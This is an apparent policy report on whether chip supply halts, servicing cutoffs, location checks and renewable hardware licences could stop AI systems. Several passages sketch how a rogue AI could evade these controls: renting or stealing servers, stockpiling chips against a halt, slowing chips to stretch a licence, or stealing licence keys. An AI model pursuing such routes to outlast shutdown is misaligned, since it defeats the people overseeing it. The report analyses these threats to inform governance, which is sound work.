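| Halt, software stops improving | 1 | 1 |

If software kept improving at its current pace, one year's expected progress would take nearly two years after a halt in chip supplies. If software improvement slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same progress would take about five years. In both cases, AI systems would keep improving after the halt.

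The threefold figure needs some defence because much larger ones have been published. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures price, which several things besides software can lower, including better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or grows 1.3-fold a year. A halt would end that improvement, and taking it out of the 13-fold figure leaves about tenfold.

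Competition accounts for some of the remainder. A company that halves its profit margin lowers the price of an answer without getting more work from its chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove this effect by comparing open models, which many competing companies sell, and it divides out the falling price of hardware. It attributes about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms.

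The result also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. So threefold is a cautious figure for an average task, and some tasks have become cheaper much faster.

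Some software gains also rely on new hardware. Developers have moved from storing numbers in 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed if the chip has circuits for the smaller format, which older chips often lack. Epoch AI thinks developers have already made most of the easy gains of this kind, so they would lose little here if chip supplies stopped.

### Would software keep improving?

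A halt might also slow software progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released, according to earlier work that Epoch AI cites.

The evidence is mixed on how large this slowdown would be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* looked at 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. That suggests researchers could still discover many improvements during a chip shortage, although the compute required for the more demanding ones roughly doubled each year.

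In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that gains from better algorithms depend more strongly on scale. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates for others from the literature, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with compute.

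These findings are compatible because a researcher may discover an improvement on a single server, while most of its benefit appears only in a very large training run. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose the part of software progress that comes from that growth. The threefold rate comes from years when compute was growing quickly, so it is probably too high for a world without new chips.

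It is even less certain whether extra researchers could make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Research labour could substitute for compute in one model but not in the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become. Ten years of data on four companies are not enough to settle the question.

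AI systems now do some of this labour, and they need chips too. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. After a halt, a laboratory would have to divide a fixed number of chips between running agents that propose experiments and running the experiments. It could also take chips from its customers. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute once, but it would have lost most of its income.

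A slowdown to between 1.5-fold and threefold a year seems more likely than a stop. Each of the five laboratories in the table would keep at least hundreds of thousands of chips, which is tens of thousands of times as much hardware as half of those 36 improvements required.

### When a halt would stop a larger training run

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long larger runs would take on half of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Like the earlier calculation, it assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

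| Size of run | FLOP | Time on half of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 17 days |
| 5 times larger | 2.5 × 10^27 | 83 days |
| 25 times larger | 1.25 × 10^28 | 415 days |
| 125 times larger | 6.25 × 10^28 | 5.7 years |

The assumption that OpenAI could use half its chips for one job is generous, because they are of several types and in many places, which would make that hard. Even so, a halt at the end of 2025 would have come too late to prevent a run five times the size of Grok 4's. It would have made the next step slow and the one after that impractical, unless software improved. A threefold software improvement would cut the 415 days to 138.

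In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026. If it did, OpenAI could still finish the run 25 times larger in 104 days after a halt now, and the one 125 times larger in about 17 months. At that rate, delaying a halt by a year lets a developer complete a run about four times larger in the same time.

To stop a particular training run, a government has to act before the chips for it leave the factory. Suppose a developer plans to start training in January 2028 on chips due from July 2027. Deliveries fall five to nine months after TSMC stops starting new wafers, so TSMC would have to stop between October 2026 and February 2027 to affect the first of those chips. Blocking the sale of finished chips works faster and could begin as late as spring 2027.

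### When a halt would stop a system that only needs to keep running

A single copy of a large model needs one eight-chip server, and the compute sold by the end of 2025 was equal to 2.5 million such servers. Halting chip supplies now could not make these servers scarce enough to keep a determined operator from finding one. It could raise the rent, but a copy that earned or stole enough money could still pay ten times the current price, or $3,840 a day.

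The amount of hardware needed to run a capable copy is also shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. A gaming computer may soon be able to run a model as capable as today's best.

Old chips would also stay useful for longer if the supply of new ones were cut off. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. Developers replace chips because better ones arrive, so without new chips they would have good reason to keep the old ones. Running a finished model, unlike training a frontier one, does not require the newest chips.

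A halt would do more against a system that has to grow. At the rate in the earlier example, ten million agents would need 1.6 million accelerators, nearly as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Based on the growth rates above, the world's stock passed that size around 2023, so a halt now couldn't prevent that many chips from existing. But while factories are running, a system could buy that many new chips over time without taking any from current users. After a halt, it would have to outbid companies already using the chips or steal from them, and some of those companies would notice.

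## How long would chips and factories run without spare parts and servicing?

If suppliers stopped sending new chips, spare parts, software updates and repair staff, most of the world's AI chips would probably still work several years later. The machines that make chips need much more maintenance, and the most advanced ones might stop working within months.

### What a data centre uses up

AI chips depend on many other parts that wear out. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months at two of Meta's research clusters, where engineers found 40 "lemon" servers that kept failing. They traced 28% of the faults to GPUs, 21% to ordinary memory modules and 15% to the connections between a GPU and the rest of its server. Network cards accounted for 8%, power supplies for 5% and optical parts, which carry data between servers as light, for 3%.

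A data centre also needs pumps, fans, coolant and updates to its firmware, the built-in software that runs each device. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card that a large data centre operator designed for itself. Two software and compatibility faults caused about 60% of the card's repairs, and engineers fixed both within 6 to 10 weeks, largely by updating firmware. An operator whose supplier refused to help would have to work around such faults, but it should run into fewer new ones if it stopped changing its software.

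Technicians are harder to replace. Google uses an AI system to diagnose broken machines, and *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cut the time for quality checks on GPUs by 28%, but a person or a robot still has to change the part.

Some servers last well without technicians. In Project Natick, Microsoft sealed ordinary servers in a capsule under the sea for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Microsoft attributed this to filling the capsule with nitrogen instead of air and having nobody inside to bump into machines or pull out cables. AI servers run much hotter, so they might not do as well.

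### Which faults a restart cures

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest.

Many faults disappear when the operator restarts a program or resets a chip. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, according to figures cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026).

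The table draws on records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and from a large training run at Meta.

| Fault | Usual remedy | New part needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU's control processor stops responding | Reboot the server | Rarely |
| The link between two GPUs fails | Reset the GPU | If the fault returns |
| A row of memory fails | The GPU switches to a spare row after a reset | Once the spare rows run out |
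| A GPU loses contact with its server | Reset it or fix a loose connection | Sometimes |
| A GPU gives wrong answers without an error message | Find the server and remove it | Often |

Delta shows that a large number of errors can come from very few chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors over 855 days on 848 GPUs. More than 38,000 were memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, and one GPU produced 99% of those. Two other kinds of serious memory fault affected six and four GPUs, which the operators probably replaced. However, the GPUs in the study were busy only about half the time or less, so they were under less strain than chips in a commercial AI data centre.

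Meta's newer failure rates are also lower than its Llama 3 rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training run on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits and high-bandwidth memory caused about 30% of them. With eight GPUs in each server, such faults occurred at a rate equal to about 3% of the GPUs a year. Meta had fixed some common faults, but it had also become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs, which an operator with no replacements could not do as freely.

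IBM's experience was much worse. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. A failed server may still contain eight good GPUs, so this figure is a better measure of how often clusters need repairs than of how long chips last.

### How fast the stock would shrink

In 54 days, the Llama 3 run had faults in GPUs or their high-bandwidth memory 220 times, equal to 1.34% of its chips, or about 9% a year. If every fault destroyed a different chip, 91% of the chips would be left after one year, 75% (0.91³) after three, and half after about seven. This overstates the loss, because a restart fixes some of these faults and the same chip can fail more than once.

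The table compares this rate with two others. It assumes that nobody repairs or replaces anything and that the failure rate stays constant.

| Rate of loss | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (Meta's newer run) | 97% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91% | 75% | 62% | 7 years |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 78% | 48% | 30% | 3 years |

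The 23 years should not be taken literally, because old hardware usually fails more often than new hardware and nobody has run modern AI chips for that long.

A widely circulated claim gives data centre GPUs a much shorter lifespan of one to three years. Tom's Hardware reported the claim, which supposedly came from an AI architect at Google's parent company. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced it to an anonymous interview and found evidence against it. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and the chief executive of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

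The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years. By Goedecke's reading of the data, more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled positions survived three years. But Titan relied heavily on suppliers. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GPUs needed three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. *SSH-Net* (2026) puts the number of GPUs in Titan's records at more than 30,000, so the machine must have used at least 11,000 replacements. Without suppliers, a fault shared by a whole batch of chips could do more damage than years of ordinary wear.

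### Making the chips last longer

An operator can take working parts from broken machines. Suppose it has 1,000 servers with eight chips each and loses 9% of the chips a year. After three years about 6,000 of the 8,000 chips still work. If the failures are scattered at random, only about 100 servers still have all eight. By moving chips between servers, technicians could fill about 750 of them and use the other 250 for spare power supplies, fans and memory. Swapping parts may be harder in newer systems such as Nvidia's GB200, where the unit of repair is a whole rack.

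A server can also keep running a model after one of its GPUs fails. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that does this by rearranging the model across the remaining GPUs. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs seven 80 GB chips at four bits per parameter, so an eight-chip server could still run it after losing one. That would leave 60 GB for conversations in progress instead of 140 GB.

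Running chips less hard probably also makes them last longer. Staff replaced GPUs about three times as often in one of Meta's two research clusters as in the other, possibly because its work was more demanding. Sudden swings in power and heat also stress chips and power supplies, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). An operator could limit each chip's power and avoid jobs that make thousands of chips start and stop together, but the chips would then do less work each day.

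### What could make them fail sooner

A cooling failure, such as a broken pump, can stop a whole hall of chips at once. Chips normally slow down or switch off before heat damages them, so the hall could restart if the operator fixed the pump. If the pump's maker refused to supply parts, the operator would need a substitute. Many companies make pumps, fans and power equipment, so these parts are much harder to withhold than GPUs.

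Poor cooling also shortens chips' lives. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner than those below.

Networks seem to wear out slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year. Serious faults affected 0.051% of the switches each month, but Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so one failure doesn't cut a server off.

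Even rare network faults are a problem for a large training run, because one failure can stop every chip. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour. Training methods that let the other chips keep working reduce the disruption from each failure. A finished model that fits on one server hardly depends on these links.

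### Servicing the machines that make chips

Chip factories depend on their suppliers every week. ASML's EUV lithography machines make their light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace parts regularly. No other company has ASML's full range of parts and knowledge. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, and that ASML could disable TSMC's machines remotely.

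No government has tested a complete halt in EUV servicing. The nearest test involved older kinds of equipment in China. In October 2022, new US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that two American makers of chipmaking equipment, KLA and Lam Research, had stopped supporting machines they had already installed at YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker.

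The factories kept running, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. But the halt in servicing was far from complete. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service machines in Chinese factories, including types the companies are no longer allowed to sell there. Bloomberg had reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire, so it either dropped that plan or applied it narrowly.

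The MATCH Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026, is meant to close this gap by pressing allied governments to require licences for servicing at listed factories and to refuse those licences by default. The listed factories include those of Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). Allies would have 150 days to comply before the United States extended its own rules to their companies, The Next Web reported. A House committee approved the bill on April 22, but it had not become law by July 22, according to TrendForce (2026), and was still a proposal in November.

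ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a servicing ban would not stop China's chip factories. 王 (2026) quotes him in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* as saying that if ASML left, another company would start servicing its machines immediately. Fouquet said this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment, and that the factories using it still ran normally. ASML has a financial interest in opposing a ban, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. But four years of continued production in China support his argument, at least for the older machines. It is much weaker for EUV machines, where no other company has the same experience.

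Fouquet also warned that ASML would no longer know what state its machines were in. That knowledge could help a government trying to limit chip production. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June the US commerce secretary told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied. Engineers who visit factories regularly are well placed to notice such a machine.

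### Weeks, months or years

The table gives rough estimates of when each kind of halt would begin to have a serious effect.

| What suppliers withhold | Serious effect begins | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and support for EUV machines | Weeks to months | How many parts the factory has in stock |
| Support for older chipmaking machines | Months, if at all | Whether other companies step in |
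| Cooling and power parts | At the first major breakdown | Whether the operator finds a substitute |
| Replacement chips for a large training run | 7 to 20 months | How many spares the operator has |
| Replacement chips for finished models | Years | Batch faults and old age |

Even a fast halt at TSMC's factories would take several months to reduce deliveries to data centres.

The estimate for training assumes that an operator needs 16,384 working chips and has 819 spares (5%). The spares would last about seven months if 9% of chips were lost each year, or about 20 months if 3% were. Cui and colleagues calculate that large systems may need 5% to 20% extra capacity to deal with GPU failures, so some operators would have larger reserves. Once the spares ran out, the operator could still train on fewer chips, but more slowly.

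A system that only runs finished models could prepare for a long halt by buying more hardware than it needs. The group of 10,000 agents in the earlier example needs 200 servers. To still have 200 servers' worth of working chips after ten years, it would have to start with about 514 servers if 9% of the chips were lost each year, or 271 if 3% were. A single copy of a model that started with four servers would, on average, have eight working chips left after almost 15 years at the higher rate. Someone would still have to move the chips and keep the power and cooling running.

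## Can chips already sold be made to need continued permission?

AI chips would probably keep working for years after their suppliers stopped helping, so cutting off supplies has little effect on a system that already has enough chips. Some researchers therefore want chips to have features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that would let a supplier or regulator check on the chips or stop them after sale.

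CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) made an early case for building security features into chips. It argues that export controls have to be very broad to work by themselves, which hurts American companies and may push other countries to build supply chains that exclude those companies. Security features could instead achieve some of what the controls are meant to achieve.

The main proposals are to check where each chip is, to make it stop unless someone renews its licence, and to seal it in an enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. Only location checks appear to be in commercial use.

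### Checking where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check works. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

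Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a signal and gets a reply two milliseconds later. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to make a round trip. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip, so the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate a missing one.

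The technology for tracking chips is fairly easy to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working version for Nvidia's H100 that a small team made in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips for security. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates location from signal delays and servers' self-reported data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That equals only about 3% of the number of GB200 and GB300 chips it had sold by the end of 2025.

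*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a national system would be affordable but not cheap. It recommends that an independent body run the landmark servers and that inspectors visit sites where something looks wrong. Such a system would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but CSET thinks the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

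Location checks would do little against an AI system running on a server in a permitted location, such as Ohio. They could still help after investigators had identified a front company, by confirming whether its servers were at the address on the invoice, but somebody would then have to go there and switch them off.

### Licences that run out

A renewable licence would stop the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which the licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key.

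Researchers call this "offline licensing" because the chip can check a key without an internet connection. An operator could defeat an ordinary remote off-switch by blocking the signal that triggers it. Disconnecting a licensed chip would not keep it running, because the chip stops unless a new key arrives.

Some existing chips might be able to require continued permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that manufacturers could add a basic licence check through a firmware update within a year. The chips would need three fairly common security features: accepting only genuine firmware, blocking a return to older versions that lack the check, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

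Firmware may be too easy to defeat if the chip's owner can open the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips. Each block would separately check for a current licence, so disabling one would not remove the chip's licence requirement.

In 2024, researchers at RAND also considered a "fixed set", in which a chip can work at full speed only with certain other chips. This would make it harder to assemble smuggled chips into a training cluster, but it would have little effect on a finished model running on one eight-chip server.

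A licence for a set amount of work can last longer than its issuer intended. A licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last an H100 30 days at 10^15 operations a second, but 60 days at half that speed. An AI system that expected to be refused a new licence could run its chips more slowly to make the current one last. A licence can expire on a fixed date only if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot alter.

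### Enclosures that enforce rules

The most ambitious design could control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through that processor.

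The guarantee processor can examine the chip's instructions and data, then send a signed and encrypted report. An owner could use the report, without handing over the model or the data, to show a regulator that a job followed the rules. The processor could also enforce the rules directly.

For example, a rule might let a chip load a developer's model only with that developer's permission. An unauthorised copy would not load, even if the operator had paid for a licence. This would help cloud providers tell a stolen model from a company's chatbot without reading the customer's data. An altered copy would be much harder to recognise.

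According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor has to be fast enough to do its checks and able to resist an attacker who gets through the enclosure. It also needs a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. An American standard, FIPS 140-3, is used to certify similar security hardware and could be a model for testing the processor.

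No chipmaker appears to sell AI chips with this design. Developing the more secure hardware could take 18 months to four years, and it might take another four years before enough chips have it.

### What refusing a licence would do

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with 30-day licences, and the renewal dates are spread evenly across the month. If the licence provider refuses all renewals, about 333 chips stop each day. Half are idle after 15 days and all after 30. The table compares this with shorter licences. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

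| Licence length | Half the chips idle | All idle | Work done after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | After 15 days | After 30 days | 150,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | After 3.5 days | After 7 days | 35,000 chip-days |
| 1 day | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | 5,000 chip-days |

With 30-day licences, the company would still get 15 days' worth of normal work from its chips after the refusal. A cloud provider can stop the same number of machines within hours, so monthly licences would be a poor way to stop an AI system in an emergency. But they would work on hardware that no cloud provider controls.

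Shorter licences stop a system sooner but make failures of the licensing service more disruptive. If the service failed for two days and operators always renewed at the last moment, every chip on a one-day licence would stop, and so would about 7% of chips on 30-day licences. Operators could protect themselves by renewing 30-day licences a week early, but the last chip to stop would then run for 37 days after a refusal instead of 30.

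The licence provider also has to know which licences to refuse. A front company with a clean record could renew its licence, just as it could open a cloud account. Licensing would at least give the provider a new chance to refuse the company every month. A chip supplier can inspect a customer's site after delivery, as Nvidia does, but by then it can't withhold the chips. If investigators knew that a dangerous system existed but couldn't find it, a regulator could refuse every renewal until an inspector had visited the applicant, though this would also interrupt a great many innocent users.

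A licence would add little if the chip's owner issued it. Google designs its own TPUs and can already turn them off, so licences would be a separate check on Google only if an outside body controlled them.

### How long it would take to cover the world's chips

A scheme that applies only to new chips doesn't affect older ones. The table shows how quickly licensed chips would become a large share of the world's compute if every new chip needed a licence. In the first two rows, all the older chips keep working. In the last row, total compute stays the same, and licensed chips replace the 9% of older ones that fail each year.

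| Growth in the world's compute | Licensed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year, as in the past year | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 33% | 70% | 87% |
| None | 9% | 25% | 38% |

Licensing would spread fastest while factories were shipping huge numbers of new chips. A government that halted production would also halt that spread, so it would have to choose between limiting the number of chips soon and controlling more of them later.

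The percentages also don't show how much hardware would stay outside the scheme. At the growth rates given earlier, the world may have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If licensing began then, the unlicensed stock would be equal to 6.6 million eight-chip servers, and about half would still work after seven years. A single copy of a model would have little trouble finding an unlicensed server, but a group of agents that needed millions of chips would find it much harder to avoid licensed ones after a few years.

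Firmware updates could bring some older chips into the scheme, but the chips' owners would have to install them. An owner hiding an AI system would have good reason to refuse. A US scheme also might not cover the AI chips that Huawei makes in China.

### The Chip Security Act and the kill-switch dispute

Lilly's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* describes a 2025 plan by US Representative Bill Foster to make chips report their location and to keep smuggled ones from starting up.

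The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is narrower. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies could verify location through inspections, written declarations or signal delays, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Exporters would also have to report evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with chips, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains.

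The bill would not let anyone turn a chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes its provision that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says that the Commerce Department would have a year to study tamper prevention and ways to verify what chips are doing, and could require such features within another two years. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, location checks would be due by about the end of June, but the other features might not be compulsory until 2030.

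China objected to the idea before Congress had voted on it. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. The regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and "remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied in August that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In his post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he also told American policymakers not to require such features. In December 2025, Nvidia announced its location software as an optional tool for managing data centres and again said there was no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software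 Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

The chip industry kept opposing a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

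The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1. In July 2026, *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators would add it to the annual defence bill. On November 12, they were still considering whether to do so. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs, which would bring renewable permission into the debate in Congress.

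On November 30, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. American neoclouds don't have to use it. Bloomberg described the wider compliance plan as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

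### Objections and replies

Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" because one flaw could let an attacker disable a huge number of chips. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

Licensing chips would create a serious security risk. An attacker who blocked the licensing service could idle every chip that depended on it within one licence period, and an attacker who stole its signing key could let any chip run. An AI system skilled at hacking would have a reason to try to steal the key. One safeguard is to require approval from three of five independent bodies for each licence, so that an attacker would have to compromise three of them to forge or block licences.

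The objection is weaker against location checks, which only require a chip to answer a signal. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say chips already send temperature and power data, so adding location is a small technical change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the new feature could give attackers a way in. Independent testing could reduce that risk.

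A government could also abuse its power over licences, for instance by idling another country's chips during a trade dispute. Nvidia compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Dividing the authority among several countries would help here too, and the FlexHEG researchers want the guarantee processor's design to be open so that owners can inspect it. But dividing the authority could also block a justified shutdown. If the United States controlled two of the five approvals, it could not stop a dangerous system unless at least one other body agreed.

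Some foreign customers might buy other chips rather than accept these controls. Petrie replies that licensing could increase sales, because governments might allow exports to buyers they would otherwise refuse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same argument for location checks. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the customer. A buyer who can't otherwise get the chips has more reason to accept a licence than one who can already buy them freely.

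Physical tampering is the hardest problem, because the owner has the chip and as much time as they like to attack it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that protection may have to withstand attacks by states, and lists this as an unsolved problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could deactivate when they detect tampering, but it presents firmware controls as an imperfect way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

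Imperfect protection could still limit large systems if an attacker had to open every chip separately. If a specialist needed a day for each attempt and ruined one chip in five, freeing the 1,600 chips in the earlier example of 10,000 agents would take about 2,000 attempts, or 100 days for a team of 20. Freeing enough chips for a single server would take one specialist about ten days. A software flaw that attackers could exploit on every chip would remove that delay.

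## Does using these levers drive customers and states to do without them?

A customer that fears losing its cloud account or its chip supply can look for another supplier, and a government with the same fear can pay to create one. If enough do, the companies and governments that can now cut off an AI system will control less of the world's computing power. So far this has happened slowly, and mostly because of political disputes unrelated to dangerous AI.

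### The erosion argument

The argument comes from the study of economic sanctions. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic or use the hub as a chokepoint to shut others out.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. In 2012 the European Union and the United States made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. This hurt Iran so much that reconnection became a central demand in its nuclear negotiations. In 2018 the United States left the resulting deal and wanted the banks cut off again. The EU objected, but the United States threatened SWIFT and SWIFT gave in. Germany's foreign minister then began to call for a separate European payment channel. France, Germany and the UK set one up in 2019. It completed a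 single transaction and closed in 2023.

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Edward Fishman (2026) argues that each use of a chokepoint leads other countries, including those not targeted, to protect themselves. After US sanctions on Russia in 2014, China launched its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 member institutions. The system does not rival the dollar, but China could expand it quickly in a crisis.

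Fishman thinks a true chokepoint needs a near monopoly, no substitutes in the short term, and much less harm to the country using it than to the target. AI chips fit the first two conditions well, since Nvidia has more than 85% of the market and a new supplier would need years to build factories. Cloud services fit less well because, although four American companies have over 70% of the market, a customer with its data in order can move in days.

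### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan. The AP report and Smith's statement could both be true, because the court could have kept its services while Khan lost his account.

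British MPs pressed Microsoft on who had made the decision. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said the court had made it, not Microsoft. When an MP said that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, Milward replied "We did", then added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court.

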